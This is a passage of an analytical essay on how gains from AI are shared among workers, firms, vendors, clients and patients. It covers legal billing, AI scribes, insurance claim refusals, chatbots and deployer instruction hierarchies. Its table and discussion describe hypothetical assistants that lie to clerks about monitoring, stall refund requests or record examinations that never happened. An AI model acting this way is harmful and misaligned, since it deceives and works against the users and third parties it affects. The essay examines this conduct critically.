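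Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers are missing out on $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That would be a large transfer to employers if AI caused it. But only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so anything else that slowed pay in a few of them could produce much of the result. The estimate also conflicts with Makridis and Johnston's finding that exposure raised wages slightly, and base pay in the ADP data shows no matching change.

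### Profits and share prices

If workers have received little of the money, the rest may have gone to company profits, which are high in the United States. Lichtenberg reports a Morgan Stanley analysis in which the profits of non-financial companies rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, to 15.2% of the value those companies added. That margin is close to the highest since the Second World War.

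Morgan Stanley attributes the increase to higher prices, not to AI. Companies charged 2.3 cents more per unit of output while their costs per unit barely changed. If AI had made them much more efficient, unit costs should have fallen, unless other costs rose at the same time. Profit from higher prices comes from customers and doesn't require a productivity gain. Lichtenberg writes that firms used AI as cover for the price rises, but the bank's figures can't show that.

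Companies may also be spending much of what AI saves them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes how firms adopting a new general-purpose technology first have to spend money and staff time on retraining people, redesigning processes and buying other software before output rises. In the claims office, if the insurer spent $80,000 on training and new systems, that would use up its extra $320 a day for the first year, assuming the office was open 250 days a year.

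Shareholders gain from expected profits as well as actual ones. American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of the increase. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to produce nearly 40% of S&P 500 earnings growth in 2026 and 2027.

Ownership of those shares is very uneven. The top fifth of earners hold 87% of directly owned shares and mutual funds. Their holdings equal about six years of their earnings, compared with roughly one year for the bottom two-fifths. A clerk who gets no raise could in principle recover the loss as a shareholder in the insurer or the vendor, but few clerks own enough shares. If AI profits fall short of what investors expect, some of this wealth will disappear without anyone having received a productivity gain.

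### Vendors, free users and lower prices

Customers pay the vendor before anyone knows whether the tool has saved money. Vendors gain less than their revenue, because they pass much of it on to chip makers, data-centre owners, electricity companies and lenders.

The vendors' own profits are less certain. In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Storm (2026) argues that important AI companies can't recover their rising costs and that a price war is building between them. Storm also regards the AI boom as a bubble and expects its effect on productivity to disappoint, which is more pessimistic than recent progress in AI supports. But the point about costs doesn't depend on that forecast, because a tool can be very useful to its buyers and still lose money for its seller if several sellers offer something similar.

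When a vendor charges less than its costs, its investors pay for part of the deployer's gain. Suppose the vendor spends $1.50 to process each claims file and charges $1. On 160 files it loses $80 a day, which is a quarter of the insurer's extra $320. The insurer records the whole $320 as a saving. If the vendor later raises its fee to cover its costs, the insurer will have to accept a smaller margin or try to recover the $80 from clerks or policyholders.

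Investors may also be subsidizing members of the public who use a chatbot for free. Economists call these users' gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $15 a month for a free chatbot gains $15 a month, but no money changes hands and gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't rise. GDP can even fall if, for example, the chatbot writes a letter that the user would otherwise have paid someone $50 to write. The user is better off, but measured spending is $50 lower. Researchers have to estimate such gains in other ways, such as asking people how much money they would accept to give up the service for a month.

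Customers also gain if deployers pass on their savings as lower prices. National figures show little sign of this, since companies' prices were still rising faster than their costs in mid-2026. But competition pushes prices down only once rivals have the same tools, and Makridis and Johnston leave open whether firms will keep the 71 cents after that.

### The $2.7 trillion estimate

One estimate of the gains from AI is far larger than any change in wages or profits that economists have traced to it. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) put the labour cost equivalent of the time AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of the 86 countries in their sample.

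Fan and Nguyen use statistics that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, publishes on samples of about a million conversations. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in some occupation and estimates how long that task takes with and without AI. Modifying existing software takes 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. Answering a customer's question saves only 0.29 hours. Fan and Nguyen multiply the hours saved by the local wage for that kind of work, then scale up the total using Claude's estimated share of the market. The result ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on the assumptions used in the scaling.

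If a programmer who earns $50 an hour does the software task, the labour cost equivalent is $162. The programmer's salary doesn't change that day, so neither the programmer nor the employer receives $162. The employer may get 3.24 hours of other work, which could be worth more or less than $162, or the programmer may go home early. If the employer later employs fewer programmers, it saves actual wages, and those savings will appear in its profits. Adding the $2.7 trillion to profits, wages and consumers' gains would therefore count some of the same hours twice.

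The method also assumes that someone would have done the task without AI. The product managers in Ranganathan and Ye's study wrote code only because they had AI, so it saved them no time. The conversations come from Claude's consumer website, so some of the users are not at work. The method may count help with a student's coursework as 2.52 hours saved at an education worker's wage, although no school pays less in wages as a result.

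The total looks high compared with the time savings workers report. If wages are about 60% of GDP in these countries, $2.7 trillion is nearly 6% of all wages. In the Korean survey, people who had used generative AI in the previous week had cut their working time by 3.8%, and many workers had not used it. AI use grew between that survey in mid-2025 and the IMF paper's latest data, from February 2026, which may explain some of the difference. Fan and Nguyen present the figure as indicative and leave open how the gain will be split between workers and firms.

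## What clients get when a provider saves time

A lawyer who finishes a contract faster may charge the client less, the same or more, depending largely on whether the client pays for the lawyer's hours or for the finished contract. Doctors and insurers earn money in other ways, so their clients can gain or lose differently.

### Ten hours of work done in six

Suppose a tool cuts the time a professional needs for a job, such as a set of contracts or a year's treatment for a patient, from ten hours to six. An hour of labour costs the provider $100. Before the tool, the client paid $1,500 under every payment method, which left the provider $500 for other costs and profit. For simplicity, the tool is free and the provider pays only for the hours it needs.

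A provider who bills by the hour charges $150 an hour. One who works for a fixed fee agrees with the client on $1,500 in advance. One paid per service, as is common in American medicine, gets $100 for each of 15 visits. One paid a fixed sum per patient, or capitation, gets $1,500 a year to look after someone, however many visits that takes.

| Payment method | Client pays with the tool | Provider has left | Change for the client | Change for the provider |
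|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $900 | $300 | Saves $600 | Loses $200 |
| Fixed fee | $1,500 | $900 | Same price | Gains $400 |
| Per service, same 15 visits | $1,500 | $900 | Same price | Gains $400 |
| Per service, 25 visits in the old ten hours | $2,500 | $1,500 | Pays $1,000 for ten more visits | Gains $1,000 |
| Fixed sum per patient | $1,500 | $900 | Same price | Gains $400 |

The hourly client saves $600 although the tool saved only $400 of labour, because the client also stops paying the provider's $50 margin on each of the four hours. If the provider sells those hours elsewhere, its total margin only returns to the original $500. It therefore has little financial reason to buy the tool unless it can also raise its rate. A rate of $183 an hour would restore the provider's $500 margin and leave the client with the $400 saving. At $250 an hour, the client would pay the original $1,500.

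Payment per service rewards the provider for filling the saved time with more visits, which are worthwhile only if patients were waiting for appointments. A fixed sum per patient discourages extra visits, even useful ones, because each costs the provider $40 of labour and brings in nothing. But the provider could spend two of the four saved hours on longer visits and still be $200 better off.

### What lawyers may charge

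The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, applied its model rule on reasonable fees to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing the tool can bill for that time and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours it would have taken to write by hand. The association also warns that charging the same fixed fee as before may be unreasonable if the tool makes the work much faster.

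The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), approved by the state's Supreme Court, takes a different view of fixed fees, concluding that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not in itself unreasonable. It reasons that time is only one of several factors in the rule on fees, and that knowing when to use AI and how to catch its errors is a skill clients can fairly pay for. The opinion accepts that market rates may fall eventually, but it would not force lawyers to give up the gain as long as clients still get value from the work.

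The two opinions differ mainly on how closely a fee should match the effort involved. In the ten-hour job, the American Bar Association would press a fixed-fee lawyer to share the $400, while Virginia would leave that to competition. Both allow hourly lawyers to bill only for the hours they actually work, which gives firms a reason to change how they charge. A firm that moves from hourly billing to a fixed fee based on last year's hours gains $400 instead of losing $200. Clients who ask for fixed fees to share in AI savings should check which hours the fee is based on.

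### What law firms have charged

The average law firm's profit grew by 13% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which is based on results from 184 American firms. Negotiated hourly rates rose by 7.3% and billable hours by 1.9%. About 90% of clients' legal spending still went through ordinary hourly arrangements.

AI probably explains little of that profit. Trade disputes and regulatory changes brought in a lot of work, and firms were also hiring. Clients paid slightly less per hour on average than in 2024 because they moved work to smaller firms, many of which charged 40% less.

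Thomson Reuters also describes how AI can save a firm money without lowering clients' bills. Firms collect only 85.6% of the value of the hours their associates (junior lawyers) work, and write off the rest. Suppose an associate spends ten hours on a document and the client pays for eight and a half. If AI removes the unpaid hour and a half, the firm saves that labour and the client pays the same amount.

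Clients have noticed few savings. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), in partnership with Everlaw, a company that sells software to lawyers, surveyed 657 in-house lawyers in 30 countries. Nearly 60% reported no noticeable savings from their outside firms' use of generative AI. The most common explanation was that it was still early, but 58% said firms had not adjusted their prices. Some clients could have received a saving without knowing where it came from, because 59% of the in-house teams didn't know whether their firms were using AI on their work.

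By 2026, large clients were asking law firms for more of the benefit from AI. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes how Goldman Sachs asked firms to disclose how much time AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings. Citigroup began asking firms to bid for work and explain their AI savings. Morgan Stanley planned to move most of its outside legal work to competitive bidding or alternative arrangements, such as fixed fees, by the end of the year. But the head of the Citigroup group that advises law firms said there was still no formal, firm-wide shift away from hourly billing.

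The average rate for associates at the largest American firms reached $798 an hour, up 33% since 2023. After an increase that large, a client's bill falls only if the hours fall by more than a quarter. In the ten-hour job, the rate would rise from $150 to about $200, so six hours would cost about $1,200 and the client would save $300 instead of $600. Rates would have risen somewhat without AI, since wages and other prices also went up.

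Clients in Britain have made similar complaints. James Kachel, general counsel of the catering company Compass Group, said its legal spending on acquisitions had not fallen far enough, even though its law firms had invested heavily in AI (Legal Futures, *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs*, 2026). Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group questioned paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost. As buyers, both have an interest in saying that prices are too high, but neither reported receiving a large discount.

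A client can also do the work itself. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that corporate clients increasingly use their own legal teams and AI tools instead of law firms. This alternative gives them bargaining power, much as an outside option does for a worker. A bank that can draft a contract in-house keeps the whole saving if it does so, and can credibly threaten to leave a law firm it still uses. Someone who needs a lawyer once, for a divorce or a house purchase, has far less bargaining power.

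### KPMG and its own auditor

The clearest reported case of a client citing AI savings to get a lower fee comes from accounting. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that KPMG International told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI. KPMG, itself one of the world's largest auditors, threatened to find another auditor if the fee did not fall significantly.

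Accounts filed at Companies House, the UK's company register, show that KPMG International paid $357,000 for its 2025 audit, 14% less than the $416,000 it paid in 2024. It would have paid in sterling, so the exchange rate affects that percentage. AI's role in the fee cut is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks. KPMG would not comment on the arrangement, and Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiations.

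KPMG reportedly also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster. Either argument could have justified a discount without AI. KPMG, a knowledgeable client with a credible threat to leave, got a lower price, but nobody outside the talks can say how much of the $59,000 discount was due to AI. Other clients had less success. A survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every European country it covered except one.

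KPMG told the Financial Times that AI also brings costs, and that its most likely effect on audits is to improve their quality. If so, clients and investors could benefit even at the old price, because auditors would miss fewer errors. Clients would find that benefit hard to check, so an auditor might prefer to offer it instead of a discount.

### AI scribes and doctors' bills

In medicine, patients often pay only part of the bill, and an insurer or the government pays the rest. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people over 65, assigns each service a number of *relative value units*, or RVUs. The number reflects the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and the cost of malpractice insurance. Medicare paid about $32 per unit in 2025, so a visit worth two units brought in about $64. A longer or more complex visit is worth more units if the doctor's notes support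 the higher charge.

AI scribes write those notes, so they can affect the charge as well as the time the doctor spends typing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at UCSF who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Relative to the others, adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs and had 0.80 more patient visits a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's prices, the extra RVUs come to $3,044 per physician a year, assuming the physician works all 52 weeks.

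UCSF reports increases of 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits. At those rates, adopters would otherwise have billed about 31 units for 29 visits, or 1.1 units a visit. The extra 0.80 visits would account for roughly 0.9 units, or half of the increase in units. The other half came from billing more for each visit. The study's separate estimate of that increase was 0.04 units per visit, or about $1.30.

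The extra visits probably benefit patients, since they provide appointments that would not otherwise have been available. The higher charge per visit is harder to judge. Suppose a doctor treats a patient's diabetes and also adjusts a blood-pressure drug, but writes down only the diabetes. The doctor has earned a higher fee than the notes support, and a scribe that records both problems corrects the bill. If the scribe instead makes a routine question about blood pressure look like treatment, the doctor is *upcoding*, or billing for more complex care than the patient received.

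Holmgren said it remained an important question whether the gains came from more services or from changes in coding. The steady rate of denials can't settle it, because insurers deny claims when the record doesn't justify the charge, and an AI scribe is good at producing a record that does. Adopters had also volunteered, so they may have differed from non-adopters, though the two groups' billing had moved in parallel before the adopters got the scribe.

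Results from elsewhere suggest that fuller recording can account for much of the effect. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the scribe's vendor reported an 11% rise in physician work units. Clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* questioned whether scribes let them see more patients, and many valued the tools for complete records and help with payment rules.

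Patients can benefit from a fuller record if the next doctor reads it and treats a condition earlier. Otherwise they or their insurers pay more for the same care. An extra $1.30 per visit adds up to $1.3 million over a million visits, which employers and workers eventually pay through higher premiums.

### How payers respond to fuller records

Paying a fixed sum per patient still leaves an incentive to record more. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a sum for each member and raises it for members with more recorded illnesses. Suppose the government pays $1,000 a month for a typical member, and scribes lead every insurer to record 10% more illness. The payment rises to $1,100 although nobody is sicker. If the government then cuts its base rate by 9%, these insurers get about $1,000 again, but an insurer whose doctors had no scribes would get $910.

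Dai and colleagues expect something like this, which would let early adopters gain for a while and leave late ones worse off than before. Small practices and clinics that serve poorer patients are the most likely to adopt late. Taxpayers fund the higher payments until the government adjusts its formula.

Private insurers can respond with their own software. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many doctors' claims for the two most complex kinds of office visit by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the charge, according to Dai and colleagues. That may recover money from doctors who upcode. It also cuts the pay of a doctor who did the complex work but wrote a poor note, which gives that doctor a reason to buy an AI scribe. The vendor then earns a fee for restoring the doctor's original income, while the patient's care stays the same.

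### Automated refusals of insurance claims

An insurer collects the premium before it knows what a client will claim, so it has more to gain from refusing a claim than from reviewing it quickly. In the claims office, the tool saves $300 of labour over 100 files, but wrongly refusing one $500 claim among them saves more if the client doesn't appeal. An insurer can gain this way without intending to, if it checks less carefully for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments.

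In the best-known dispute, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in November 2023. The suit concerned nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice. They also alleged that the program had a 90% error rate, on the grounds that patients who appealed usually won. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for staff and families.

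The 90% figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong overall. By the families' own account, only about 0.2% of members appeal, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the families' account was true.

Drawing on insurers' own records, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years, but other policies changed too, so the figures don't show how many refusals the software caused.

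Cigna faced a dispute over a simpler system. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared the diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it, and the doctors signed off refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system did not use AI, applied mostly to inexpensive tests, and helped it pay doctors faster. Both accounts could be right, since software that approves matching claims immediately can also let a doctor refuse the rest without opening the file.

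Wrongful refusals cost an insurer less when fewer clients appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that people appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage's refusals of advance approval in 2023, and that insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. Insurers can keep the money from the 88.3% of refusals that nobody appealed. These figures cover decisions by people as well as software, and some reversals happen because a doctor sends in a missing document.

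Clients gain from the same technology when an insurer uses it mainly to approve claims. If software approves simple claims in seconds and passes every doubtful one to a clerk, policyholders get their money sooner and the clerk has more time for each hard case. The insurer still saves labour, but it gives up the savings from hurried refusals.

### When a chatbot saves money and costs time

Customer service is usually free to the client, so the provider has no fee to cut when a chatbot lowers its costs. Clients gain if the chatbot answers faster than a person would, and lose if they have to explain the problem to the chatbot and then again to a person.

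Let *r* be the share of problems the chatbot solves. Suppose every client tries it first, at a cost to the deployer of *b* per chat, and those it fails go on to an agent, who costs *s*. A client whose problem it solves saves *g* minutes, and one it fails loses *l* minutes. The deployer saves money, and clients as a group save time, when

$$r>\frac{b}{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r>\frac{l}{l+g}$$

respectively. If a chat costs 50 cents, an agent costs $6, a success saves the client four minutes and a failure wastes five, the deployer comes out ahead once the chatbot solves more than 8% of problems. Clients come out ahead only above 56%. At 30%, the deployer saves $130 for every 100 clients, who together lose almost four hours.

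A 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner found that chatbots' resolution rates ranged from 17% for billing disputes to 58% for returns and cancellations. With the figures in this example, a chatbot at nearly any rate in that range would save the deployer money but take more of clients' time. But most of those chatbots predated generative AI, and current ones can do much more.

In early 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that satisfaction matched that of human agents. If the company's own figures are right, customers saved a lot of time. But in 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that concentrating on cost had lowered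 quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

Clients can also gain when AI assists an agent instead of replacing one. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support agents using AI had shorter chats, which saved customers time as well.

The way a deployer measures success can hide the time its clients lose. Many firms measure containment, the share of chats that end without a human agent. A client who gives up in frustration raises that figure as much as one who gets an answer. Vendors' fees can have the same flaw. When the software company Intercom introduced its Fin chatbot in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each resolved conversation, and it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. Deployers could catch some of these failures by messaging clients the next day to ask whether the problem was solved, but this might also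 lower the figures that justified buying the chatbot.

A chatbot can also give a wrong answer that costs the client money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, and Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct rule.

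In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for information its chatbot gave. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

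The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but under its reasoning the deployer pays for a chatbot's mistake. Clients benefit only if they notice the error, keep a record of the conversation and pursue the claim. Even with a screenshot, Moffatt waited more than a year for the money.

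## AI systems that follow the deployer before the user

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt by mistake, but a deployer can also instruct an AI system to favour the deployer, and the person using the system usually can't read those instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should handle such instructions. Broadly, a deployer may restrict the help a model gives users but may not make the model work against them. It is often hard to tell which an instruction does. The rules also give less protection to people who are affected by a system but never use it.

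### What the deployer controls

Suppose the claims office puts a chat assistant on its website. It pays to use a vendor's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the insurer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. Each time a policyholder writes a message, the software sends the conversation so far, preceded by a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions such as which topics to cover and when to pass someone to a clerk. The policyholder sees only the chat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and may have different goals from the people who wrote them.

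The insurer also decides which tools, or programs, the model can run, for example to look up a claim, send an email or make a payment. If the assistant can look up a refused claim but can't reopen it, the policyholder won't get a review in the chat, however good their argument is. The policyholder can't easily tell a missing permission from a company rule or a technical fault.

The insurer's software can timestamp and store every message without indicating this to the model, so the model may have no information about whether anyone will read the conversation or why. OpenAI points out that a model used through the API can't detect whether there is a user separate from the deployer, or what that user can see.

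Finally, the insurer chooses the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on the same legal rule under the same conditions and found that compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model may therefore change how well the system obeys the law without changing the prompt.

Users don't always deal with the organisation that wrote the instructions. For example, a clinic may buy an AI scribe from a vendor that pays OpenAI for the model. The vendor writes most of the system prompt and the clinic adjusts some settings, so a doctor who dislikes how the scribe behaves may not be able to find out which of them is responsible.

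### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the parties that instruct them. It has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- *Root* rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them.
- *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them, for example for younger users.
- *Developer* instructions come from whoever builds the application, usually the deployer or its vendor.
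- *User* instructions come from the person in the conversation.
- *Guidelines* are defaults that a model can drop when the context suggests it should.

Text from a tool, a file or a quotation has no authority of its own.

This list comes from the October 2025 version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a text organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

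A deployer can therefore limit an assistant to one subject, forbid it to give opinions, or explicitly override many of the defaults that would otherwise apply to users. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, which together are meant to give users and deployers as much freedom as safety allows.

OpenAI justifies this latitude in its 2025 text by assuming that deployers who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. That is plausible for a shop's product search, since an annoyed customer can go to another shop. It is less plausible for refunds, because the customer has already paid, and hardly plausible for a clerk whose employer picked the assistant, because the clerk can escape it only by changing jobs.

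The hard rules limit what a deployer can do to users, but mostly in extreme cases. A deployer can't override OpenAI's root rules against breaking the law or exposing private personal information. OpenAI also commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. But some protections apply only to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users that they can find out about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and that customisation won't override anything above the guideline level. It encourages other deployers to follow these principles but doesn't require them to. Users of the same model can therefore have stronger protections in ChatGPT than in an insurer's chat window. They can ask ChatGPT for advice about a claim, but only the insurer's assistant can look the claim up.

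In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls the deployer an operator and asks Claude to treat it rather like a trusted employer. Claude should follow even odd-looking restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but operators get less benefit of the doubt for instructions that could do more harm. They may limit or adjust how Claude helps users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should also not manipulate users against their interests or help with illegal acts against them, such as unauthorised data collection.

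Anthropic's text distinguishes more explicitly between restricting help and acting against users, but it leaves the model to judge which reasons are legitimate. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's models also have to use judgment, since they are supposed to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. For example, a deployer that tells a bot to discuss only deliveries probably doesn't want it to ignore a customer who reports that their new heater is on fire.

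Neither document describes exactly what a model will do. OpenAI's own tests put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover everything in the Model Spec, including style, so they don't show how often models mishandle a conflict between deployer and user. OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

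### Restricting help and acting against someone

The difference is easier to see in particular instructions. In this table, the middle column holds the ones that are hard to classify.

| System | Restricts help | Depends on the details | Acts against someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's assistant | Answers only questions about claims | Sends managers each clerk's time per file | Assures clerks that nobody records their speed |
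| Retailer's bot | Refers refund requests to a phone line | Offers store credit before a refund | Denies that a customer has a legal right to a refund |
| Clinic's scribe | Drafts notes but suggests no billing codes | Reminds the doctor to document every problem treated | Records an examination that never took place |

In the claims office, a manager who learns that a clerk now finishes a file in 24 minutes can raise the quota. An assistant that reports the clerk's pace gives the employer information to use against the clerk, which goes further than withholding help. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules clearly forbid this. Many employers can lawfully measure work, and the manager might only want to know who needs training. A model following OpenAI's hierarchy should send the report unless doing so breaks the law or another higher-level rule. A model following Anthropic's constitution should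 refuse if the data collection is unauthorised, but it often can't check whether it is.

A clerk might ask the assistant whether it reports how fast people work. The assistant can decline to discuss its instructions, and the clerk then knows to ask someone else. But if it does report this and answers no because the employer told it to, it deceives the clerk about something that may affect the clerk's pay. A clerk who believes the answer might work as fast as possible during the week used to set the next quota.

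But the model may never have to make this choice, because the insurer's software can calculate time per file from its own log and email the result to the manager without instructing the model. A rule about which instructions the model should refuse would not prevent this.

A retailer gains directly from discouraging refunds. Suppose 1,000 customers a month are entitled to $80 each, and a bot gets 100 of them to give up. The retailer keeps $8,000 a month. If the bot can't process refunds but gives customers the right phone number, they lose a few minutes. If it keeps changing the subject to deliveries and never says that it can't help, some will conclude that they can't get their money back. This is why Anthropic's requirement that the model tell users what it can't do matters, even though it does not oblige the retailer to offer more help.

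Offering store credit first is ordinary salesmanship if customers can decline once and get their money back. If the bot makes the offer five times or invents a deadline, it is obstructing the customer. Only the retailer can see the combined effect, though, because the model handles each conversation separately. An instruction to mention store credit warmly might look harmless in every chat and still cost customers thousands of dollars a month between them.

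The scribe differs from both of these because its user may want the same thing as the deployer. If the clinic pays doctors partly by the units they bill, a higher billing code benefits both the doctor and the clinic. An instruction hierarchy settles disagreements between deployer and user, and here they don't disagree, so the patient or insurer who pays the higher bill has to rely on the model's rules about honesty, harm and the law.

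Those rules clearly exclude inventing an examination, but they give much less guidance on an instruction to choose the higher code whenever the notes could support either. Asking the doctor to document everything treated could lead to fairer bills or to upcoding. The scribe has the recording of the visit, which an insurer's reviewer usually lacks. A deployer that wanted accurate bills could have the model flag every billed item it can't find in the recording. But the clinic has little reason to ask for this feature, because it would be paying for something that lowers its income.

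### People affected by a system they do not use

A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The model developer, the deployer and the user are principals, but a patient whose visit an AI scribe records is not. If the patient asks during the visit to leave something out of the record, the request reaches the model as part of a recording and carries no authority under OpenAI's hierarchy. The doctor can still tell the scribe to respect the request, and the model can treat it as a clue to what the doctor would want.

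A monitored worker can lose protection in the same way. A clerk who talks to the assistant is a user and is owed honest answers. When a manager asks the same assistant to list the five slowest clerks, the manager is the user and the clerks appear only in the data. They don't know about the request, so they can't point out that one of them spent the month on disputed claims.

People outside the conversation have some protection. OpenAI's rules against illegal and seriously harmful acts cover them too. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, so a model might warn the manager that files per day is a poor measure when some files are harder. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. But being considerate towards a clerk is a weaker duty than representing the clerk's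 interests, and a model can fulfil it while still producing the list.

People in this position often have the most at stake. If the list is wrong, a clerk on it might lose a job, while the manager loses little.

### Advertising in AI assistants

In ChatGPT and similar products, the company that develops the model also deploys it. It may have to please advertisers as well as users, because advertising pays for some users' free access.

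*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the official policies of the main assistants as of May 2026. OpenAI was testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some people on its free and cheapest plans, and said the advertisements did not influence the answers. Microsoft's Copilot also placed advertisements below the answer, with a passage explaining how each related to the conversation. Google could place them above or below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. Perplexity said that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its responses.

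In August 2026, OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings independent audits, data access for researchers, and duties concerning risks to consumers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both developments.

These policies apply to particular products, not to everything built on the same model. A retailer can build a shopping bot on a model whose developer keeps its own chatbot free of advertising. The retailer does not need to buy an advertisement, because it can write its preference into the system prompt.

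A visible advertisement is also only the simplest kind of commercial influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds:

- promoting a particular product
- framing a whole category favourably
- steering the user towards an action
- shaping what the user prefers over time

Someone who asks how to sleep better might see an advertisement for a mattress, get an answer that makes mattresses sound more important than caffeine, receive help booking a showroom visit, or come to see sleep, over months, as something to spend money on. Labels work best for the advertisement. They help less with the slanted answer, because a user can't correct for the slant without knowing how the answer would otherwise have read.

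Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x\mid do(\pi),u,c)-P(x\mid do(\varnothing),u,c)$$

Here *x* is the event that the promoted product is recommended or chosen, *u* is the user's preferences, and *c* is the context. The first term is the probability of *x* when someone imposes the commercial intervention π, and the second is the probability without it. Users see only one of these conditions, but an experiment can estimate the probability under both.

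### What happens when a deployer tells a model to sell

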